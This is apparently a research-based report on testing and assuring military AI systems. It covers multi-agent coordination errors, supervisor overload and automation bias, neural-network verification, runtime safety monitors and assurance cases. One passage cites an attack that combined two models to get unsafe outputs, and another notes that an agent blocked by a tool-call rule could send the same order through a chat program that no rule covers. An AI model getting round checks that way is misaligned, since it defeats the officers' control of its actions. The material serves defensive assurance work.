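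A hypothetical planning system has three subagents, which are agents that each handle part of a task. One plans supplies, one plans strikes, and one plans intelligence collection. An orchestrator, the program that assigns the work, then merges the three plans. Each plan can be sound by itself, but the three may rest on different assumptions about where forces will be and when. For example, the supply plan might deliver fuel at noon to a battalion beside a river, while the strike plan moves that battalion across the river at ten.

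Testers would find that conflict by comparing the two plans, but comparing plans in pairs can miss conflicts among three or more. Suppose the force has ten trucks and three plans that each need four. Any two of the plans can be carried out together, since they need only eight trucks, but all three cannot, since they need twelve.

Human staff officers used to notice such conflicts while coordinating their plans. Richard and colleagues point out that the orchestrator takes over this coordination, so the officers' checking is lost. Designers could restore some of it by making each subagent list the places, times and resources its plan assumes. A simple program could then add up the trucks the plans require, but it would miss any assumption that a subagent did not list.

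Richard and colleagues cite studies in which the choice of software connecting the agents affected performance about as much as the choice of AI model. They therefore want approval of the whole system to be reconsidered whenever someone adds an agent or changes which agents report to which, because testing a new agent alone would not be enough.

Attackers can exploit combinations too. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who used two AI models together obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model produced them less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination, so the 43% figure doesn't predict how often a military team of agents would fail. But the result means testers should attack the assembled system as well as its parts.

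### Errors that gain authority

A report can sound more certain as agents pass it on. Suppose one agent studies an unclear image and reports a possible missile launcher near a bridge. A second agent shortens this to "launcher near the bridge", and a third adds the launcher to a list of confirmed targets. The warships' system turned a guess into an apparent fact between one officer's watch and the next, but a chain of agents could do the same within seconds.

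A repeated report can also be mistaken for confirmation. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 50% chance that the launcher is there, and then an agent that is right 80% of the time reports that it is. The probability rises to 80%. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise it to 94%. If the second agent only repeated the first agent's report, the probability is still 80%, but the commander can't know this unless the system records where each report came from.

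Richard and colleagues report that whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. Testers can measure this by planting known errors and following them through the system, a method called fault injection. They might delete the word "possible" from one message, or change the bridge's location by five kilometres in another, and record how many agents repeat the error and whether any challenge it. They could base the planted errors on a published list of 14 ways in which teams of AI agents fail, or replay errors from earlier trials.

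Some designers propose adding an agent that checks each message before passing it on. The agent could easily catch missing coordinates, but plausible, wrong ones would be much harder to catch. The design that Richard and colleagues describe is still a proposal.

### How much difference coordination makes

Estimates of how often these problems occur vary widely. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts the failure rate of systems with several language-model agents at 41% to 87%, and attributes most failures to coordination. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) cites more than 1,600 recorded runs in which coordination accounted for about 37% of failures, a lower share but still the largest category. These figures are too uncertain to predict how a particular military system would perform, but they are a good reason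 to test coordination directly.

Richard and colleagues warn that such tests may not be sensitive enough. They base this on the seven-of-ten finding on variation between runs, mentioned earlier. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, who reported that finding, describe it much more cautiously.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy tested whether AI agents do better when they are warned about earlier failures. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt 100 requests from simulated shop customers, twice each. One version of the system showed the model a summary of earlier failures at the start of an attempt. A second let the model act, then added a warning to the result if the same action had preceded an earlier failure. A third gave no warnings. On second attempts, when the first two versions could give warnings, all three succeeded 54% of the time.

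On the first attempts, there were no earlier failures to warn about, so the three versions should have performed almost identically. Yet one version beat another by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the same version did three points worse.

The two versions that were most alike on the first attempt differed by ten points in one experiment and zero in the other. Combining the results gave a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12 points. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then compared the upper limit with ten improvements reported in eight other papers, and seven were smaller.

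Those papers used different models, tasks and measures, so their results may vary less between runs. One of the ten improvements was in a text-similarity score, which is not comparable with a success rate. Even in Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's own work, the differences almost disappeared in a smaller trial with airline customers. They describe the comparison as an illustration and "not a verdict" on the designs.

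The seven-of-ten figure therefore doesn't show that most coordination designs fail to help. The 18-point difference that disappeared better supports the broader warning, because it shows how badly one comparison between two assembled systems can mislead. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that testers would need to try both versions on about 250 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point improvement, and on about 1,000 tasks to have the same chance of detecting a five-point improvement.

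### What a supervisor needs

Armed forces often answer doubts about a machine by pointing out that a person supervises it. Richard and colleagues argue that a supervisor can prevent harm only if they have an accurate picture of what the system is doing and is likely to do next, the authority to stop it, and enough time to act.

An officer in charge of twenty drones could lack the information or the authority to intervene. The display might show where every drone is but not that twelve of them are acting on the same false report. The officer might notice the problem but need a colonel's permission to recall the drones. In a coalition, it may not even be clear which country's colonel must give that permission. Richard and colleagues imagine allies connecting their planning systems to a shared one, which makes it less clear what each nation is responsible for.

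The time a supervisor has to check each output depends partly on how much the machine produces. One of Richard and colleagues' hypothetical systems continuously proposes new tasks for military units, so its speed determines the supervising officer's workload. An officer who needs 45 seconds to check a proposal can check at most 80 an hour. If the system makes 200 proposals an hour during a battle, when the pressure is greatest and mistakes are most likely to cost lives, the officer can check only 40% of them and must delay the rest or approve them unread.

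The available time also affects how well people take over from a machine. In studies of remote supervision that Richard and colleagues cite, it was one of the strongest predictors of success and often mattered more than the operator's experience.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Operators may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

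During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the losses partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and friendly-aircraft identification. People also made mistakes, and established practice was to rely on the automatic settings. A trial in which testers encouraged crews to question the machine would not have reproduced that practice.

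*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. A test that measured only whether operators resist bad advice would miss this kind of mistake.

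To study what makes people follow advice, Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a picture of an aircraft and decide from the shapes of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to either an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

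Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. People who had done well in practice rounds were also less likely to change their answers.

These rates include people who corrected a mistake, so they measure willingness to follow advice more than bias. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Still, the pattern suggests testers should not assume that a little familiarity with AI makes operators more careful.

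### Taking over when automation fails

Operators who perform well while a machine is working may perform badly when it fails. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments on this problem. As machines did more of the work, routine performance improved and people's workload fell. But people also understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. This harm was most likely once machines went from analysing information to choosing actions.

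Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. A likely explanation is that people who only monitor a machine take in information passively, so when it fails, they have to work out what is happening before they can act. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied, so improving a machine can make its supervisor less useful.

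Researchers disagree about how far the effect applies to professionals. The 18 experiments included little evidence from real operators in complex workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators in a full-scope simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that problems with the simulation and its measures weakened this conclusion.

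A test team can stage failures with the operators who will use the system, so it doesn't have to settle the dispute. The operators should first work with the machine long enough to come to expect it to be right. The machine should then fail without warning, while testers record how long each operator takes to notice the failure, understand it and regain control. A second group doing the same task without automation would provide a comparison.

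Trials of how operators respond to an unexpected machine failure are expensive because each operator is fully surprised only once. After the first failure, most people watch the machine more closely. A trial with thirty operators therefore produces about thirty useful measurements, however many failures the testers stage.

### Testing the supervisor

The Department of Defense acknowledges that its models and measures for teams of people and machines are "not yet comprehensive or mature". Richard and colleagues call supervision the largest gap they found, and they leave it to later research to assess methods for testing it. But testers can already measure several things that show whether a supervisor is effective.

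The approval rate is the easiest measure to record but one of the hardest to interpret. Suppose a planning system makes 1,000 proposals, 30 of them dangerous, and two officers each review all 1,000.

| | Careful officer | Inattentive officer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous proposals rejected | 27 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 3 of 970 | 29 of 970 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Dangerous proposals approved | 3 | 29 |

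Both officers approve proposals at the same rate, but the inattentive one lets through almost ten times as many dangerous proposals. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise when a system improves, and also when approving its proposals becomes a habit. A US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons similarly said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgement, if any (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

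Recording why an officer rejected a proposal is more useful than counting rejections. If an inattentive officer's reasons have nothing to do with the flaws in the proposals, testers can see that the reviews are not working. But the reasons don't reveal the errors that the officer missed.

Testers can plant proposals they know to be bad among the ordinary ones and count how many the supervising officers reject. If officers reject 54 of 60 planted proposals, the catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 95% if the results are independent. Testers should also record how many sound proposals the officers reject, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every error.

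Planted errors must be rare, or officers will be more alert than they would be in service. If testers plant an error in one of every 100 proposals, they need 6,000 proposals to include 60 errors. Reviewing them at 45 seconds each takes 75 hours. Testers could divide the work among several officers, but each must work long enough for approval to become routine.

The planted errors must also resemble real ones. An officer can easily notice an order that sends a tank battalion into a lake. Real errors are more likely when information is unclear or reports conflict, which also makes them harder to detect. A catch rate based on obvious errors would overstate how much protection the officer provides. To test whether officers rely too much on alarms, testers should also stage situations in which the system should raise an alarm but doesn't.

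Testers should measure time to intervene from when the officer could first have seen the problem until the machine stops. An average can hide failures. Suppose a weapon fires 30 seconds after the first sign of a mistake. In 50 trials, the officer typically stops it in 18 seconds, but in ten of them the officer takes more than 30. The average might be under 30 seconds even though supervision failed in a fifth of the trials.

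Testers can measure trust with a questionnaire that asks people how far they agree with statements. Kahn and colleagues used seven statements, including that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. These questionnaires are cheap, but people's answers may not match their behaviour. The study compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets' average trust score was 0.61 and the civilians' was 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians.

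Testers should measure people's behaviour directly and use trust scales to help explain it. The important measure is whether people follow the machine more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

### Can better displays and training help?

Defenders of human supervision can reply that many of these failures come from bad displays and poor training, which armed forces can improve. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that displays which make a machine's workings clearer tend to improve operators' awareness and performance. But the results vary between tasks, and some displays add to operators' workload. Explanations can also increase over-reliance if they make a wrong answer sound more plausible. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs prompt people to check the machine's advice for themselves.

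For the officer with twenty drones, such a display might show the original picture behind each reported sighting and prompt the officer to look at it before sending other drones there. This would help reveal false reports but would take time. Testers could compare it with a simpler display by measuring the catch rate and the time to intervene.

The West Point study is the most direct evidence about training. Cadets did the aircraft-identification task from the nine-country experiment, and Kahn and colleagues took their civilian participants from that experiment. The researchers analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

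| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The estimates in the last row adjust for age, sex, practice results, trust and AI background, so the gap is not simply due to the cadets' greater skill at the task. Cadets receive military training and some instruction in AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this probably helps, though they acknowledge that they have not proved it. Nobody assigned people to West Point at random, and the cadets took part in 2025, three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. An army could get a clearer answer by training a randomly chosen half of a group of operators and then testing the whole group.

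Training may also reduce one kind of error without reducing the other. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice equally often, in about 45% of the rounds. This figure probably overstates distrust. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people who kept their answer because the advice agreed.

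More instruction is not always better. In the nine-country experiment, people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI followed its advice more often than those with the least. The experiment compared different people rather than tracking the same people through a course, so it can't show that a short course would increase over-reliance. But an army that gives its operators such a course should test them for over-reliance before and after.

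What operators hear about a machine's test results can also affect whether they follow its advice. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser, whether human or AI, as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still undergoing tests. The description made little difference to the civilians. It was no guide to accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right, though the cadets' response would be sensible in real life. A favourable test report can therefore make operators rely on a machine more, even in conditions that the tests did not cover.

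## Proofs, and limits enforced during operation

Some failures happen too quickly for any supervisor to stop. If an officer takes 18 seconds to stop a drone flying at 20 metres per second, it will travel 360 metres in that time. A simple program could monitor the drone's position and react within a fraction of a second, if engineers can state exactly where the drone must not go. If the limit is that precise, they can sometimes also prove, as no number of trials can, that the software will keep the drone within it.

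### Checking every case in a model

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system meets a requirement. Engineers write the requirement as a property, a precise statement such as "the two drones never end up waiting for each other". They also write a model, a simplified mathematical description of how the system behaves. A proof then shows that the property holds in every case the model allows. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), the most popular method is model checking, in which a program compares the requirement with all possible executions of the system.

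Two drones that meet in a narrow pass may each keep giving way until their fuel runs low. In a simple model, each drone is approaching, waiting or through the pass, which makes nine combinations. A model checker would find that the drones can get stuck with both waiting, and would list the steps that led there. Engineers might then add a rule that the lower-numbered drone goes first, and the checker could confirm that the drones no longer get stuck, whatever order they arrive in.

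That proof wouldn't apply to the real drones if the model assumed a working radio and the enemy jammed it, because neither drone would learn the other's number. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers often can't verify a complex system itself and have to verify a model of it. The model must keep every feature that matters to the requirement, but engineers can't include a hazard that nobody has thought of. They also have a reason to leave out details, because each one multiplies the combinations that the checker must cover.

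### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is already a mathematical object, so engineers can try to prove things about the network itself. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual form of the problem. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of unacceptable outputs S, a verifier tries to show that:

f(x) is not in S, for every x in X

X might contain every version of one photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than 1%, and S every label except "truck".

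The verifier can't try these versions one by one, so it calculates with ranges. Suppose one artificial neuron doubles its first input, subtracts its second, and outputs the result or zero, whichever is larger. If the first input is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. This proves that the output never exceeds 1.5 for any of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges. Over many layers, the calculated ranges become wider than the true ones, and the verifier may have to split X into smaller sets and repeat the calculation on each. In the worst case, the work grows so fast with the size of the network that the verifier stops without an answer.

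An annual competition shows how far these tools have come. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on a main set of 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, in 1,182. Its results on four groups of problems were:

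| What the network does | Parameters | Problems settled | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes safe states for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Recognises objects indoors when the camera moves slightly | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 99 of 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Sorts small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 | 33 |

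Tools have made real progress on the collision-avoidance problems. When researchers first posed them, some took days to settle and runs on others never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The 80% result on photographs probably understates what the winner can do, because the organisers of that group had removed the easiest problems.

The properties are narrow, however. In the indoor problems, the camera might move by a hundredth of a millimetre, while a drone's camera moves by metres. A proof about small changes to a photograph of a truck doesn't cover the same truck in snow. To state a property that does, somebody would have to define mathematically every picture that counts as a truck in snow.

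Networks that are easier to verify can be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to resist small changes to pictures. When the permitted change was about 3% of the brightness range, one such network recognised 57% of its test pictures. The verifier could prove for only 35% of the test pictures that no permitted change would make the answer wrong. When the permitted change was a quarter of that size, a similar network recognised 84%, and the verifier could prove this for 66%.

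Language models are much harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten fragments, and a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. Researchers can sometimes prove things about a model's internal calculations instead. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) did this for parts of the first two layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. This result falls far short of a proof about the orders a military planner would write.

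Verifiers sometimes give wrong results. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, on a group of problems designed to hide counterexamples. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold on the drone's own processor. A test team that relies on a proof should check it with a second tool. Such tools may be getting easier to build. Two people built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months using an AI coding assistant, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

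### Agents that keep to their own beliefs

Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and other researchers avoid much of this difficulty by putting the machine's high-level decisions in a separate program, called a rational agent, and verifying only that program. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines rational agents as programs organised around goals, beliefs and intentions. A belief is a stored statement that the program treats as true, such as "this route enters a forbidden zone". Other software, which may include neural networks, turns camera pictures into beliefs and the agent's choices into movements.

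Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, argue that the most crucial thing to verify is that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. For the reconnaissance drone, the property might be:

whenever the agent believes that a route enters a forbidden zone, it does not choose that route

Suppose the agent has six yes-or-no beliefs, such as whether fuel is low and whether the truck is in sight. A model checker can go through all 64 combinations and the possible transitions between them. It needs no model of the valley, the weather or the enemy, because the property concerns only what the agent chooses given its beliefs.

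The proof doesn't show that the agent's beliefs are true. It would rule out only one of the four possible causes of the drone's flight across the hospital zone, a planner that gave the zone too small a penalty. In the other three cases, the agent would not believe that its route entered the zone, so it could choose that route without violating the property.

Fisher and colleagues give a similar example of a car that breaks the speed limit. It may have a false belief about the limit, or it may speed on purpose because it has concluded that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. Certifiers need to know which of these happened, and they need to know what the law requires before they can write the property. According to the paper, drivers in Germany were not allowed to break the limit even in a life-threatening situation.

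The same limitation applies to agents that follow ethical rules. Charisi and colleagues describe an agent with a ranked list of principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", which chooses the action that violates them least. The agent relies on other sources to identify which principles each action would violate. Engineers could prove that it always follows the ranking, but it may still do harm if those sources fail to mark an action as harmful.

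Verifying that the parts of a machine work together is harder than verifying one part. Leahy and colleagues give the example of the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away", which involves recognising the pedestrian, deciding to stop and working the brakes. Engineers describe each of these in different terms. Verifying any one of them may be feasible, but it is unclear how to verify that a machine's picture of its surroundings is correct. A proof about the agent is still useful because it completely rules out one cause of failure, so testers can concentrate on the others. But it depends on designers keeping the decisions in a separate program with readable rules, and a language-model planner has no list of beliefs to check.

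### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance is a way to limit a controller that engineers cannot verify. A separate, simpler mechanism watches the system in operation and overrides it before it leaves a safe region. Each cycle, which may last a fraction of a second, works like this:

1. The main controller proposes an action. Engineers treat it as untrusted, so it can be a neural network or anything else.
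2. A monitor uses the machine's position and speed to predict whether a simple backup could still keep the machine safe after that action.
3. If it could, the machine carries out the action.
4. If it couldn't, a switching rule gives control to the backup, which might do nothing except brake and hover.
5. The rule returns control to the main controller only when the machine has some margin again, so that control doesn't flicker back and forth at the limit.

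The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the drone flies at 20 m/s straight towards the edge of the hospital zone. It brakes at 5 m/s², starting 0.5 seconds after the order.

Distance covered before braking: 20 × 0.5 = 10 m

Braking distance: 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 m

Total: 50 m

The monitor must therefore order the stop at least 50 metres before the boundary. At 40 m/s the drone would need 180 metres, so a fixed margin would either be too short at high speed or stop the drone earlier than necessary at low speed.

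Engineers describe the safe region with a function h(x), where x is the machine's current state, including its position and speed. The function is zero or more in safe states and negative in all others. For the drone, h can be the number of metres to spare: the distance to the boundary minus the distance the drone needs to stop. The monitor then enforces two conditions:

h(x) ≥ 0

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h(x)

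The engineers choose the positive constant α. The second condition lets h fall quickly when it is far above zero, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. When h reaches zero, it may not fall at all. A machine that starts in the safe region and always meets this condition therefore never leaves that region.

If α is 0.5 per second, the limits for a drone that is still flying at 20 m/s are as follows:

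| Distance to boundary | h | Fastest permitted fall in h | Braking the monitor must order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 100 m | 50 m/s | None |
| 90 m | 40 m | 20 m/s | None, but any closer and the drone must slow down |
| 70 m | 20 m | 10 m/s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 5 m/s², the most the drone can do |

In steady flight, h falls by 20 metres per second. Each 1 m/s² of braking reduces that rate by 4 metres per second, because a slower drone needs less room to stop. A larger α would let the drone keep its speed for longer and then make it brake harder.

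The calculation is reliable only if the numbers in it are accurate. If a tailwind cut the drone's braking to 4 m/s², it would need 60 metres to stop, and a drone that began braking 50 metres from the zone would end up 10 metres inside it. If jamming shifted the drone's estimated position by 15 metres, it could go another 15 metres too far. Testers therefore have to measure the weakest braking, the longest delay and the largest position error, and engineers have to make the margin large enough to allow for them.

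Many machines are too complicated for a formula like this, so engineers may train a neural network to describe the safe region instead. The competition's control problems tested whether every state such a network labelled safe met the safety limits, and whether the machine would stay in the safe region once there. The answer was yes in six cases and no in the other six, so a learned safe region needs its own proof.

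The backup can be harder to design than the monitor. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car whose brakes have become weaker. A monitor can detect this, but that doesn't determine whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or avoid dangerous roads. A small drone can usually hover, but a jet has to keep moving. A backup that turns a drone away from a forbidden zone might turn it towards a mountain, or towards another drone whose backup has just done the same. Stopping can be dangerous too, because a drone that hovers at every false alarm is an easy target, and an enemy who can fake the drone's position data can make it stop.

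### Evidence from flight

The best-known mechanism of this kind in military aviation is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began installing in F-16 fighters in 2014. Its software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft will hit the ground unless it recovers immediately, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 the system rescued a student pilot in Arizona who had lost consciousness in a hard turn. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

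This is strong evidence that a simple override can work in real flight, though under favourable conditions. The ground is stationary and mapped, and nearly every pilot wants to avoid it. The "untrusted controller" is also a trained human, and the Air Force still examines its pilots even though they have the system.

In 2023, a test programme using the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, produced the first dogfight between a human pilot and an AI, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025). Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reported that an AI-controlled F-16 had carried the Air Force secretary at more than 550 miles an hour while it pursued a crewed jet.

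In April 2026 the X-62A flew two further test programmes. In one, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the aircraft towards airborne targets, and made 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). In the other, the Air Force installed an autonomous agent from an outside supplier and tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits that users had set. Kohler's account for the Air Force, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes both programmes but doesn't report how often the rules intervened or whether they ever failed.

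The United States is now moving this work to ordinary fighters. In July 2026, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying one of the F-16s converted for autonomous flight, while a person supervised and could intervene (DARPA, 2026).

These flights show that AI can fly a fighter through demanding manoeuvres with real sensor data, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if the 27 intercepts were independent and none of the attempts failed, the zero-failure calculation would show only that the failure rate was below about 10.5%. To judge the safety rules, a test team would need to know how often the AI came close to a limit and what happened each time, because a flight in which it never approached a limit does not test the rules.

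### Checking what software agents do

Designers can also enforce limits on software that has no body. A planning agent affects the world through tool calls, requests to other programs to do things like send a message or reserve a truck. Richard and colleagues describe languages in which testers write precise rules for these calls, such as rules on which kinds of action need prior authorisation. Before another program carries out a call, a checker reads it and blocks it if it breaks a rule.

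Suppose a planning agent decides to move a fuel convoy. It writes a call with the convoy's name, the destination and the time. The checker looks for a valid authorisation code from an officer, finds none and blocks the call. The check doesn't depend on the agent's reasons or how it worded them, so it works equally well after developers replace the language model.

Richard and colleagues also describe a two-stage design. Before deployment, engineers write a policy on what the agent may do and formally verify it. During operation, the checker only has to compare each proposed action with the policy, which is fast. Another proposal sets a minimum probability that the agent will comply, because a system that varies between runs cannot guarantee compliance every time. A minimum probability may be acceptable for a rule about the format of a report, but a rule about opening fire needs a checker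 that blocks every violation it can detect, because an agent that complied on 99.9% of 10,000 calls would still break the rule ten times.

A rule covers only the actions its author thought of. If the agent can't send the convoy an order through the command system, it might send the same words through a chat program that no rule mentions. Blocking every tool and action that the policy doesn't explicitly allow is safer, although it also blocks useful actions that nobody foresaw. A checker that looks at calls one at a time can miss combinations, such as requests that together need more trucks than the force has, so it has to keep a running total.

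Richard and colleagues report that researchers have tried these checks on vendors' software for agents, but only under a narrow range of conditions, so the evidence for them is still limited. They caution that a mission goal in ordinary language, such as "support the main attack", is less specific than the property engineers need to prove. They therefore recommend the method for the outer limits of a mission, such as "do not task units outside this area".

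### Why the main controller still needs testing

A verified monitor that stops every forbidden action would make some testing of the main controller unnecessary. Testers would not have to show that the drone's planner never sends the drone toward the hospital, because the monitor would turn it back. Engineers could also replace the planner, or let it learn, without repeating the proof about the boundary, as long as the drone still flew and braked in the same way. For systems that change after their trials, this is probably the most useful benefit of runtime assurance.

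But the monitor enforces only the limits it was given, and a drone can obey all of them and still fail its mission. It might hover over its own base all day and find no trucks, or follow the wrong truck and send soldiers to the wrong house. Only tests of the main controller can show whether the drone does its job.

A poor controller also makes the safety mechanism less safe, because the controller relies on the backup more often. Suppose the backup fails once in 1,000 interventions. If a good controller needs it once in 100 flights, the drone will enter a forbidden zone about once in 100,000 flights. If a bad controller needs it ten times on every flight, the drone will enter one about once in 100 flights. Testers should therefore count interventions in every trial and treat a rise as a warning, even when every intervention succeeds.

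The most serious objection concerns limits that nobody can write down. A monitor can check a boundary on a map by comparing positions, but no sensor measures whether a person is a civilian, which depends on what the person is doing, on the surroundings and on the law. Charisi and colleagues note that programmers can build in general concepts only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. A programmer might replace "civilian" with "carries no visible weapon", but a farmer with a hunting rifle would then lose the monitor's protection.

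Even that reduced rule needs a recogniser to find the weapon, so the monitor has the same weaknesses as the system it checks. Suppose the main recogniser mistakes one civilian in 100 for a fighter, and the monitor's recogniser is equally accurate. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about one civilian in 10,000. But if half of the main recogniser's errors came from blurred pictures that also caused the monitor to make the same mistake, both would be wrong about one in 200.

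Commanders can sometimes replace a limit that a monitor can't check with one that it can. For example, they might allow a weapon to fire only inside a marked area at sea, for two hours, after people have checked that no civilian ships are there. The monitor can reliably enforce the area and time limits, but the safety of civilians depends on that check being correct and on no civilian ship arriving afterward.

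## Deciding whether the evidence justifies use

Someone has to judge how far to rely on the test results when deciding whether troops should use the drone, and that person rarely has time to read thousands of flight logs. Engineers therefore summarise the reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them.

Richard and colleagues divide an assurance case into three parts. The claims are what must be true for the system to be acceptable, the evidence is what testers have observed, and the argument is the set of reasons why observations made under test conditions apply in the field. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part for agentic systems, which undermine the eight assumptions that usually support it.

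### An assurance case for the drone

Suppose the army has frozen the reconnaissance drone's software and added a monitor that turns it back from forbidden zones. A short assurance case for letting it fly alone might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The drone enters a forbidden zone on fewer than 1 in 2,000 flights |
| Operating envelope | Open farmland, daylight, no snow, wind below 10 m/s, satellite navigation working, all zones loaded before take-off |
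| Evidence from ordinary flights | On 200 live flights, the monitor had to turn the drone back four times, and never more than once on a flight |
| Evidence from staged approaches | Testers steered the drone towards a boundary 300 times, and the monitor stopped it every time |
| Argument | The drone enters a zone only if its planner heads there and the monitor then fails, and both are rare |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or immediately if the software, the aircraft or the region changes |
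| Owner of the remaining risk | A named officer, who must withdraw the drone if the monitor starts to intervene more often |

The four interventions in 200 flights show, with 95% confidence, that the drone needs the monitor on fewer than 5% of flights. The 300 successful stops show, with the same confidence, that the monitor fails in less than 1% of attempts.

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

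Because each limit has 95% confidence, the combined figure has at least 90% confidence. Testers who didn't split the problem this way would need about 4,600 flights without a zone entry to show the same thing.

The saving depends on an assumption that the staged approaches were as hard for the monitor as the ones the planner causes. The planner might head for a zone mainly in a tailwind, when the drone needs the most room to stop. If it does, and testers staged all 300 approaches in still air, the monitor could fail in service far more often than 1 time in 100. A critic who reads the argument can find this gap and ask for approaches with a tailwind, which would be much harder to do from a report that listed only the 500 successful trials.

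The case also needs a claim about whether the drone does its job. If it found the right truck on 180 of the 200 flights, testers could be 95% confident that it does so on at least 85% of such flights. Both calculations treat the flights as independent, so the team would have to spread them over many days and valleys.

An operating envelope is useful only if somebody can tell when the drone has left it. Instruments can measure the wind, and the drone can detect some jamming by comparing its satellite position with readings from its other sensors, but nothing directly measures whether the enemy still behaves as the testers expected. The case should list possible changes in enemy behavior as an open uncertainty, and the named officer should watch for signs of them.

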